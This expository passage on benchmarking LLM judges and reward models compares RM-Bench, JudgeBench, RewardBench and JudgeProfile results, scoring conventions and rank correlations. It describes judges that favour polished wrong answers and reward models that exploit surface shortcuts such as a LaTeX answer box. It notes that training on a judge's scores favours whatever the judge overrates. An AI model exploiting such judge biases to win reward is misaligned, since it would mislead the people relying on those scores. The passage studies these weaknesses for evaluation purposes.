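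In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average of nearly 40 reward models. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics pairs, it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong solution.

### Scores in 2026

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report more recent results on 500 RM-Bench prompts, as part of a wider comparison of judges. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer Skywork reward model, and JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation.

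| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| JEV | 89.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 91.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% |

All three do about equally well when the correct answer is also the more elaborate one, and a test of only such pairs would have ranked Skywork first. GPT-6's accuracy falls by 1.7 points from normal to hard pairs, JEV's by 8.8 and Skywork's by nearly 17. Skywork still scores well above its 2024 predecessor's 46.6%, though the samples differ.

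GPT-6 is also slightly less accurate on easy pairs than on normal ones, so its small fall is not evidence that it prefers polished answers. But its accuracy fell more on chat prompts than the pooled figures show. With each pair shown in one order, it scored 86.8% on these prompts when the styles matched and 77.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Its accuracy hardly changed on mathematics and code, and rose slightly on the two kinds of safety prompt. JEV's accuracy on chat prompts fell from 87.7% to 68.2%.

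Preferring a long wrong answer is easiest to justify in chat, because the answer may contain more correct information than the concise one despite its planted error. Wu and Aji's experts also tended to prefer a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one. This preference is harder to justify in GPT-6 and JEV than in those experts, because Li and colleagues told the models to put factual correctness first and not to prefer an answer merely for length or confident style. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, since rewriting an answer in another style can change its content.

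Misleading style also made JEV's mistakes harder to catch. When JEV was at least 90% confident after judging a pair in both orders, it was wrong on 1.5% of easy pairs, 3.0% of normal pairs and 7.9% of hard pairs. A system that sends pairs to a stronger judge only when JEV's confidence is low would miss those errors.

Li and colleagues also used LLMBar pairs, which they took from the larger benchmark RewardBench. JEV matched GPT-6 on the Natural pairs but trailed it by 18.2 points on the Neighbor pairs. To get a Neighbor pair right, a judge has to notice that a competent answer addresses a slightly different question from the one asked. In 2026, a cheap judge could still be worse at this than a strong one.

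### What a score on adversarial pairs can establish

In an adversarial set, the answer that looks better is wrong in nearly every pair, far more often than in ordinary pairs, so a judge that learned to penalise polish could score well without being any better at judging. On Neighbor pairs, a program that recognised the weak model's writing and always chose it would get nearly everything right without reading the instruction. One of the rules that Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 was against extra content, and it could raise scores in the same way because extra content often marks the wrong answer in LLMBar. GPT-4's accuracy on the Natural set rose from 93.5% to 95.5% with the rules, so they did no visible harm there, though a small drop in accuracy could easily go undetected in a set of 100 pairs.

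In Liu and colleagues' mathematics results, a reward model from the Tülu 2.5 family, trained on the Nectar preference dataset, scored 63.6% on hard pairs, more than twice as much as Skywork's 2024 model. But it scored 47.8% on normal pairs and 32.1% on easy ones. It could not tell right from wrong in normal pairs, where the two solutions had the same style. It preferred plainer answers, which helps only when the plainer answer is correct. A ranking by hard accuracy alone would have placed it above Skywork's model because of this preference.

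RM-Bench exposes such a model because its easy pairs mirror its hard ones. LLMBar has no equivalent, since its Natural pairs use different instructions and do not systematically make the better answer more polished. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Subtracting hard accuracy from easy accuracy on RM-Bench gives a similar measure for elaborate style. The result is 0.2 points for GPT-6, 12.8 for JEV, 21.3 for Skywork-Reward-V2, 42.4 for Skywork's 2024 model, and −31.5 for the Nectar model on mathematics. A judge that guesses would score zero, so the measure is useful only alongside normal accuracy, and GPT-6 does well on both.

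*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that training against length bias can lead reward models to prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. This fault would raise a model's score on a benchmark whose wrong answers are all long.

A test can detect a blanket penalty on length by including pairs in which the longer answer is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the one by Thakur and colleagues, pairs complete answers with shortened versions. Its five judges picked the complete version 92% to 100% of the time, so none of them simply preferred brevity. Style was still the largest bias the paper measured.

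Passing a test for one kind of surface appeal is weak evidence that a judge will resist the others. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it misses other biases, such as one reward model's preference for code without explanation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers several more, including a preference for answers that cite authorities, sound certain or give specific details. It limits the difference in length between the answers in those tests so that a preference for long answers isn't mistaken for a preference for citations.

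A low score on adversarial pairs, especially one below chance, is good evidence that something other than the stated criterion drives a judge's verdicts. It does not measure the judge's error rate in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the better-looking answer is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that judges scored above 65% on one benchmark, where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs. When the researchers removed other pairs to raise that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

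The underlying bias can be large. A judge's overall accuracy is ma + (1 − m)b, where m is the share of misleading pairs, a is its accuracy on those pairs, and b is its accuracy on the rest. If a judge scores 65% when m is 0.32 and 52% when m is 0.5, and only the mix of pairs has changed, then a is about 16% and b is about 88%.

JEV shows that a balanced mix of pairs can hide a judge's weakness. Among JudgeBench pairs whose answers clearly differed in length, it chose the longer answer 45.9% of the time, and the longer answer was correct in 49.7% of them. These figures don't suggest a bias toward elaborate answers, yet JEV lost almost nine points on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Misleading pairs are likely to be more common when a model trains on a judge's scores, because training favours whatever the judge overrates.

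## Test pairs labelled by checking the answer

In RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs, the wrong answer is one that a model gave when trying to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues built all of JudgeBench from such wrong answers and did not change the answers' style. They assumed that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

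### Building JudgeBench

The method works with any set of questions whose answers a program can check. Tan and colleagues took theirs from three difficult collections. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplied logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench supplied problems from programming contests. The procedure has four steps:

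1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. An answer checker marks each response right or wrong.
3. The researchers drop any question on which the responses were all right or all wrong.
4. They pair a right response with a wrong one from the same question.

For MMLU-Pro, Tan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to finish by writing the letter of its choice five times in a row, and a program searched for that string. GPT-4o-mini was given the question, the response and the correct option, and separately checked whether the response had chosen that option. The researchers discarded responses on which the two checks disagreed. In one such case, GPT-4o correctly chose option I in a question about jaw muscles but wrote "IIIIi", so the program found no answer. Without the second check, this response could have entered the benchmark as a wrong answer, and a judge could have been marked correct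 just for noticing the typo. The two checks agreed on 97.7% of 7,000 responses. The researchers used the same double check for LiveBench, but for code they used LiveCodeBench's own checker.

The third step determines how hard the pairs are. The 7,000 responses covered 1,400 questions, which is five each. If GPT-4o has probability p of answering a question correctly each time, the chance that five independent attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

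1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.9 and 5% when p is 0.99, so the filter removes most questions that GPT-4o answers reliably. The filter kept only 347 of the 1,400 questions.

By the same formula, a question also survives 41% of the time if the model picks one of ten options at random (p = 0.1). GPT-4o was prompted to guess if it could not work out the answer, so some of the "correct" responses may be lucky guesses, with no sound argument for a judge to recognise.

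| Category | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, 11 pairs from each subject | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 |
| Total | | 350 |

With so few pairs, small differences between judges mean little. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points on the whole benchmark and 15 points on coding. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770, six models kept the same order, but their scores moved by up to 4.3 points.

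### Why all the answers come from one model

Tan and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model, although using two models would have been simpler. They did this because a weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and because a judge could learn to recognise each model's style. Judges also tend to favour answers from the model they run on. In JudgeBench, the right and wrong responses average 562 and 561 tokens, so a judge gains nothing by preferring long or short answers.

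The benchmark consists of questions that are difficult for GPT-4o, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and obtained 270 pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs | Accuracy on Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude beat GPT-4o by 7.7 points when judging GPT-4o's answers and lost by 9.1 points when judging its own. Claude's score fell by 19.5 points between the two sets, but not all of that is due to judging its own work, because GPT-4o also scored 2.7 points lower on Claude's pairs, even though it was no longer judging its own answers. Suppose Claude's pairs are h points harder for both judges, and judging one's own answers lowers either judge's score by s points. Then h + s = 19.5 and h − s = 2.7, so h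 = 11.1 and s = 8.4. This estimate is rough, because the two effects may differ between the models, and knowledge questions make up 57% of Claude's pairs but 44% of GPT-4o's. Still, a penalty of about eight points is larger than the gap between the two models on the original benchmark, so JudgeBench cannot fairly rank the model that wrote its answers against the others.

The penalty matters less now that few people would choose GPT-4o as a judge. But newer judges also catch older models' mistakes more easily. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 170 of Claude's pairs, it was right on 94.7%. To be difficult for current judges, a new version of JudgeBench would need harder questions and a newer model to answer them, and that model would then be at a disadvantage as a judge.

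### What a guessing judge would score

Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing and say that most of the fine-tuned judges they tested scored well below it. But the score for guessing under two-order scoring depends on how the judge guesses.

Let r₁ be the probability that a judge picks the right answer when that answer comes first, and r₂ the probability when it comes second. If the judge never declares a tie and its two verdicts are independent, it gets credit with probability r₁ × r₂.

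That is why flipping a coin scores 25% (1/2 × 1/2) and always choosing the first answer scores 0% (1 × 0). However, a judge that guesses consistently, for example by always choosing the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet, scores 50%. Its two verdicts always favour the same answer, which is right half the time.

Ties change the result again, because a correct choice in one order and a tie in the other earns credit. If a judge declares a tie with probability t and otherwise flips a coin, its expected score is

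((1 − t)/2)² + 2t(1 − t)/2 = (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4

The score starts at 25% with no ties, peaks at 33% when a third of the verdicts are ties, and falls to zero when all of them are.

Ties explain most of PandaLM's low reported score of 13.1%. Of its 700 verdicts, 479 were ties and 62 were unusable, so it chose an answer only 159 times. A judge that guessed with the same frequencies, independently for each order of the answers, would score about 17%, or less if its ties tended to fall on the same pairs. PandaLM could also read only 2,048 tokens at once, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of long answers. The score shows that PandaLM could not do the task, rather than that it preferred wrong answers. By contrast, its 16.5% on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, where guessing would score 50%, reflected a preference for wrong answers.

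A judge can easily score close to zero. Tan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, an open model, without training it to judge. With one prompt, it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. With another, it declared 618 ties and scored 6.6%. JudgeLM-7B scored 25.1%, almost exactly what flipping a coin would score.

Scores slightly above 50% can also be further above chance than they look, because a reversed verdict counts as a failure. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the Skywork series scored 53.4%. It was right in both orders on 187 pairs, wrong in both on 97, and reversed its verdict on the other 66. When it was consistent, it was right 66% of the time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict, and Tan and colleagues call this no better than random guessing. That would be true only if GPT-4o never reversed its verdict. If it reversed its verdict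 on 20% of pairs, it was right on 64% of the rest.

Li and colleagues report JudgeBench results both ways for the same judges, with no ties allowed.

| Judge | Right in a single order | Right in both orders | Verdict changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 91.7% | 3.1% |
| JEV | 78.6% | 74.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 58.3% | 26.3% |
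| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| Laya English | 48.9% | 9.1% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini was right on 73% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, so it does not appear to be guessing, even though its 52.3% score is close to a 50% baseline. Laya English, a small open model, does appear to be guessing, since it was right in both orders on 32 pairs and wrong in both on 39. Its scores of 48.9% and 9.1% differ because its verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, and neither score suggests that it prefers wrong answers.

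### Comparing judges with reward models

A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping their order doesn't change the scores. It therefore can't lose credit for inconsistent verdicts, and a reward model that gave each answer a fixed random score would get 50%. A judge that compares two answers can lose credit both for failing to identify the right answer and for giving a different verdict when the order is swapped.

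If a judge never declares a tie, its accuracy in a single order, averaged over the two orders, is R + I/2, where R is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders and I is the share on which its verdict changes when the order is swapped. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge therefore averages 53.4 + 18.9/2 = 62.9%. A Skywork reward model of the same size, built on the same Llama model, scores 62.3%. A single verdict from either is about equally likely to be right, although their scores in the results of Tan and colleagues are nine points apart.

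The choice of score can also change which system looks better. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 71.1%. GPT-4.1 scores 0.6 points higher when each pair appears in one order, but 12.8 points lower when it has to be right in both orders.

Tan and colleagues concluded that small reward models match much stronger language models, partly because Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%. The reward model's immunity to position bias is a real advantage, but the comparison understates how often Claude can recognise the right answer. Any verdict that Claude reverses when the answers are swapped counts against it, and the reward model cannot make such reversals. Single-order accuracies are a better comparison for someone who will ask a judge for one verdict per pair, with the order chosen at random.

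### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-6

JudgeBench scores have risen quickly, but part of the apparent rise comes from changes in scoring.

| Source | Judge | Score | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56.6% | Both orders, ties allowed |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Both orders, ties allowed |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | Both orders, ties allowed |
| | o1-preview | 75.4% | Both orders, ties allowed |
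| | o3-mini (high) | 80.9% | Both orders, ties allowed |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | One order |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | One order |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 92.9% | Both orders |

The fairest comparison is between o3-mini's 80.9% and GPT-6's 92.9%, since both were tested with a change in the order of the responses. The error rate fell from 19.1% to 7.1%, but the tests differed in other ways. Tan and colleagues had each judge write its own answer before comparing the two responses, which had raised GPT-4o's score from 50.9% to 56.6%. Li and colleagues asked for a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, and ran GPT-6 at its low reasoning setting.

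Much of the early improvement came from models that reason at length before answering. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 20 points on logic puzzles and 17 on coding, but by only about 5 on knowledge and 4 on mathematics. Longer reasoning can help a judge trace a program but can't supply a fact it never learned. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a model judges these pairs about as accurately as it solves the underlying problems. Knowledge questions, even without the MMLU-Pro mathematics ones, also account for 13 of GPT-6's 24 remaining errors.

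Reward models improved over the same period. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one on preferences from annotators with relevant degrees or work experience. It reached 73.7%, compared with 64.3% for the best reward model in the original paper. A reward model that wrote a critique before scoring got 75.1%, or 78.6% when the researchers averaged 32 attempts. Training on coding preferences alone gave a JudgeBench coding score of 54.8%. The annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench counts only correctness. A reward model trained on general, scientific and coding preferences together scored 66.7%, though with 42 coding pairs the difference is only five pairs.

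The strongest judges now score around 93% on JudgeBench, which is close to saturation. At that level, a gap of less than about four points between two judges could easily be chance. Some of the remaining errors may also come from wrong labels, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found in several judge benchmarks. JudgeBench can still separate cheaper judges. JEV scored 78.6% with each pair shown in only one order, and the best of 21 open models of a similar kind scored 82.6%.

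### RewardBench's code and mathematics pairs

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced an older and broader test, designed for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and the pairs cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the labels are based on preferences or rules about behaviour, and only the reasoning section tests correctness.

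Its code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming problems with working and buggy solutions, and the judge should pick the working one. Its mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the individual steps of model-written solutions as right or wrong, and the judge compares a correct solution with an incorrect one.

Both sets are saturated, so correctness labels alone do not make a test hard. Tan and colleagues report that the best reward models reached 97% on them, and they suspect contamination, because developers often train reward models on PRM800K. In the sample used by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 got 99.3% of the code pairs and all of the mathematics pairs right. JEV got every code pair right but only 76.2% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, where GPT-6 scored 97.6%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the bugs in RewardBench are visible in the text, while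 a judge has to work out what a JudgeBench program does.

A reward model may not need to do mathematics to score highly on the mathematics pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct solutions put their final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore get these pairs right by preferring the box. JudgeBench avoids this shortcut because both answers in each pair come from the same model and prompt.

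### How RewardBench 2 sets its labels

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with sets of four answers, usually one right and three wrong. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty widely used benchmarks and found no overlap, which reduces the risk that a model has already seen them.

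| Set | Prompts | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program that checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Whether the answer responds to the original prompt or an altered one |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human review |
| Ties | 102 | Manual review |

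For Factuality, models answered some prompts normally and others under a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then marked each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which the two agreed, and spot-checked the results. These labels are less reliable than an answer key because both models can make the same mistake, in which case a judge that assesses the answer correctly is marked wrong.

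Each prompt in Precise Instruction Following includes an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". A program checks which answers follow the constraint, and the researchers made sure by hand that the answer that did was not worse in other ways. The label reliably shows whether an answer followed the instruction, but not whether the answer is true.

The Math set ranges from middle-school physics to university calculus and chemistry. The questions came from users and had no answer key, so the researchers used majority voting to find questions with one apparently correct response and three incorrect ones. They then checked every item by hand, because a majority can be wrong and programs often misread final answers.

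Focus borrows LLMBar's method and uses answers to slightly rewritten prompts as the three wrong answers. Malik and colleagues checked that the method worked but did not check each item, so a "wrong" answer to a prompt that changed only slightly could occasionally still serve the original request.

Of the last two sets, Safety covers when a model should refuse, and Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On Ties, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

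In RewardBench 2, only the Precise Instruction Following and Math subsets, 343 prompts in total, have labels that come from a program or from a manual check of every answer against a solution. It is therefore a correctness benchmark only in the broad sense that its labels do not record which answer people preferred.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses human labels to test judges on instruction following. It has 842 prompts and more than 6,000 responses, compared with 160 and 640 in the equivalent part of RewardBench 2. Judges assess individual responses and rank several at once, whereas in RewardBench 2 they only have to pick the best of four.

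### RewardBench 2 scores

Choosing among four answers lowers the score for guessing to 25%, but it also lowers the scores of good judges. A reward model that is right on 95% of pairs will rank the right answer first 0.95³ = 86% of the time, if its comparisons with the three wrong answers are independent. Leading models on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, so under this assumption the new format accounts for less than half of the drop. The rest must come from harder material or from shortcuts that no longer work.

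Malik and colleagues report these results, among many others.

| Judge or reward model | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Focus | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 98.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 86.2% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama, 8B, 2024) | 69.9% | 42.5% | 62.8% | 96.2% | 73.1% |

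The average hides differences that matter when choosing a judge. Gemini beat Skywork's newer reward model by 12 points in Math but trailed it by 18 in Focus. The six sets also count equally, so one prompt in Precise Instruction Following affects the average about three times as much as one in Focus. For language model judges, the researchers tried two methods, choosing the best of four answers and rating each answer separately, and reported the better result, which slightly inflates these judges' scores.

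Skywork's first place also calls for some caution. Land and Bikel found that this reward model agrees unusually often with labels that appear to be wrong, possibly because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers tuned it too closely to them.

Later papers often use only part of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, then sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other five sets for developing its method. Li and colleagues tested 20 prompts from each of those five sets. GPT-6 got 75% right, JEV 73% and a Qwen-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 79%. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 had scored 22 points higher than that same reward model. With only 100 prompts, the four-point gap on RewardBench 2 could be due to chance, but the fact that GPT-6 lost such a large lead suggests that the two benchmarks test different abilities, even though neither relies on votes for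 the more appealing answer.

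## The same judges scored on both kinds of benchmark

Preference and correctness benchmarks rank judges in broadly similar order when the judges range from very weak to very strong. The rankings match much less closely when all the judges are strong, and for some datasets the order reverses. Small test sets and varying procedures explain part of the difference. Much of the rest comes from how judges weigh qualities such as length against correctness.

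The first comparison of this kind could not establish whether the two kinds of benchmark rank judges in the same order. Tan and colleagues ran five models on JudgeBench, on LLMBar and on three tests of agreement with people: MT-Bench, LLMEval and FairEval. JudgeBench was the hardest, with a top score of 64%. Its best and worst models were 31 points apart, compared with 33 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Those figures describe difficulty and spread, and two benchmarks can differ in both while ranking models identically. Five models are also too few to test whether rankings agree, because two unrelated benchmarks would rank them identically, or with only one neighbouring pair swapped, one time in 24.

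### Twenty-one judges on six benchmarks

*JudgeProfile*, from September 2026, has enough judges for a meaningful test. Its researchers collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets and gave them to 21 language models with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge picked an overall winner and also compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and factual accuracy. The attribute comparisons were run with the answers in both orders and took 182.7 million calls. The researchers kept a quarter of each dataset for testing and left out pairs whose reference label was a tie.

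Two of the six most directly relevant datasets, JudgeBench and PPE Best-of-K, use correctness labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the PPE benchmark, whose Best-of-K part draws on tests with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science and instruction following. The other four datasets record people's votes: a general sample from Chatbot Arena, PPE's own sample from the same site, Arena votes on expert-level questions, and the MT-Bench votes from 2023. The figures below are the judges' accuracies before any adaptation, in per cent, with the number of test pairs in brackets.

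| Judge | JudgeBench (154) | PPE Best-of-K (627) | Arena (1,000) | PPE Human (1,000) | Arena-Expert (449) | MT-Bench (783) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 89.6 | 75.9 | 62.2 | 67.4 | 62.4 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.3 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
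| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3 | 76.7 | 61.3 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.7 | 75.8 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 63.7 | 51.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2 | 76.4 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 65.0 | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
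| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9 | 62.8 | 59.1 | 66.4 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 63.0 | 73.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 60.4 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 64.8 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 59.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 58.4 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.5 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 65.0 |
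| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.6 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 47.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1 | 50.1 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 46.6 |

To get a rank correlation, rank the judges on each benchmark, giving tied judges the average of the ranks they share. Then take the difference d between each judge's two ranks and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of judges. Gemma-4-31B, for example, ties for fourth to sixth place on JudgeBench, which gives it rank 5, and comes first on Arena. Its d is 4, and it adds 16 to the sum. Over all 21 judges the sum for these two benchmarks is 362, so ρ = 1 − 2,172/9,240 = 0.76. The same calculation for every pair of benchmarks gives:

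| | PPE Best-of-K | Arena | PPE Human | Arena-Expert | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| PPE Best-of-K | | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Arena | | | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| PPE Human | | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Expert | | | | | −0.18 |

The three sets of Arena votes correlate with the two correctness benchmarks at 0.65 to 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.61 to 0.72 at which they correlate with one another. So although a correlation of 0.7 between preference and correctness may look low on its own, these votes give no sign of a separate "preference order" that correctness benchmarks miss.

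Measurement error lowers observed correlations, and a standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Assuming the three Arena sets measure the same thing, their reliability is their average correlation, 0.65, and the reliability of the correctness benchmarks is taken to be 0.93. The average correlation between the two kinds of benchmark is 0.71, so the corrected correlation is 0.71 / √(0.65 × 0.93), or about 0.91. By this rough estimate, ranking these 21 judges on a much larger sample of votes would give almost the same order as JudgeBench.

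The estimate depends heavily on which judges are compared. Three very weak models rank at or near the bottom of all five benchmarks other than MT-Bench, as they would on any sensible test. Eight of the 21 judges are Qwen models, so they are not independent cases. JudgeBench and PPE Best-of-K both use questions from MMLU-Pro, which may raise their agreement. Among the ten judges that did best on JudgeBench, its rank correlation is 0.82 with PPE Human, 0.51 with Arena and 0.10 with Arena-Expert. Someone choosing between strong judges would learn little about one kind of score from the other, although correlations based on ten judges are very uncertain.

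### What small test sets can hide

The ranking of Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B seems to clearly reverse between the two benchmarks. Kimi leads on JudgeBench by 93.5% to 88.3%, and Gemma leads on Arena-Expert by 66.4% to 59.0%.

Kimi's lead over Gemma on JudgeBench is eight pairs out of 154, or 5.2 points. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.0 points for Kimi and 2.6 for Gemma. If their errors were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be 1.96 × √(2.0² + 2.6²), or about 6.4 points, which is larger than the lead. Both judges scored the same pairs, so their errors probably overlap and the true margin may be smaller. Kimi missed ten pairs, and its lead would be statistically significant only if Gemma got no more than about four of those ten right.

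On Arena-Expert the lead is 33 pairs out of 449, or 7.3 points, just above the margin of error of about 6.3. But chance often exaggerates the most striking contrast in a table of 21 judges. Kimi's other results are also evidence against a real conflict between correctness and popularity, since it came first on PPE Human, second on MT-Bench and fourth on Arena. Removing Kimi alone raises the correlation between JudgeBench and Arena-Expert from 0.69 to 0.82.

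Noise matters more on the preference sets because their scores are close together. Fifteen judges score between 59.0% and 63.7% on Arena-Expert, where each score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. On Arena, fourteen judges score within 4.1 points of each other. The same fourteen range from 58.4% to 93.5% on JudgeBench.

This compression is the most important practical difference between the two kinds of benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B and Gemma-4-26B tie on Arena at 62.2%, but they score 58.4% and 89.6% on JudgeBench, a gap too large to be chance. A single person's vote is hard to predict, and many votes don't depend on correctness. Suppose correctness decided one vote in ten. A 31-point difference in the ability to recognise right answers would then move the Arena score by about three points, which is the sampling margin for 1,000 pairs. So two judges with equal preference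 scores can differ greatly in how well they recognise correct answers to hard questions, even though the two benchmarks rank judges similarly overall.

### Seeing a quality and caring about it

MT-Bench does not fit this account. Its correlation with JudgeBench is −0.11, and the larger Qwen models, which are among the best on JudgeBench, agree with its human voters only about half the time. With 783 test pairs, sampling error can't explain that.

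*JudgeProfile* offers an explanation by splitting a verdict into two steps. In the first, which it calls perception, the judge compares the answers on each attribute. In the second, prioritization, it weighs those comparisons to reach a winner. The researchers describe the second step with a logistic model:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here dᵢ records which answer the judge found to have more of attribute i, wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and b is any general bias towards answer A. The model describes a judge's behaviour, not its internal workings.

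In an invented example with two attributes, answer A is correct and answer B is longer, so d is +1 for correctness and −1 for length.

| Judge | Which answer it thinks is correct | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Sum | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Q | A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| R | B | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 8% |

Q and R would both score badly on a correctness benchmark. Q correctly identifies A as the correct answer but still chooses B, so reweighting its criteria would fix its verdict. R gets the facts wrong, and giving correctness more weight would make it more likely to choose B. If the reference label came from a person who wanted the fuller answer, Q and R would both score better than P.

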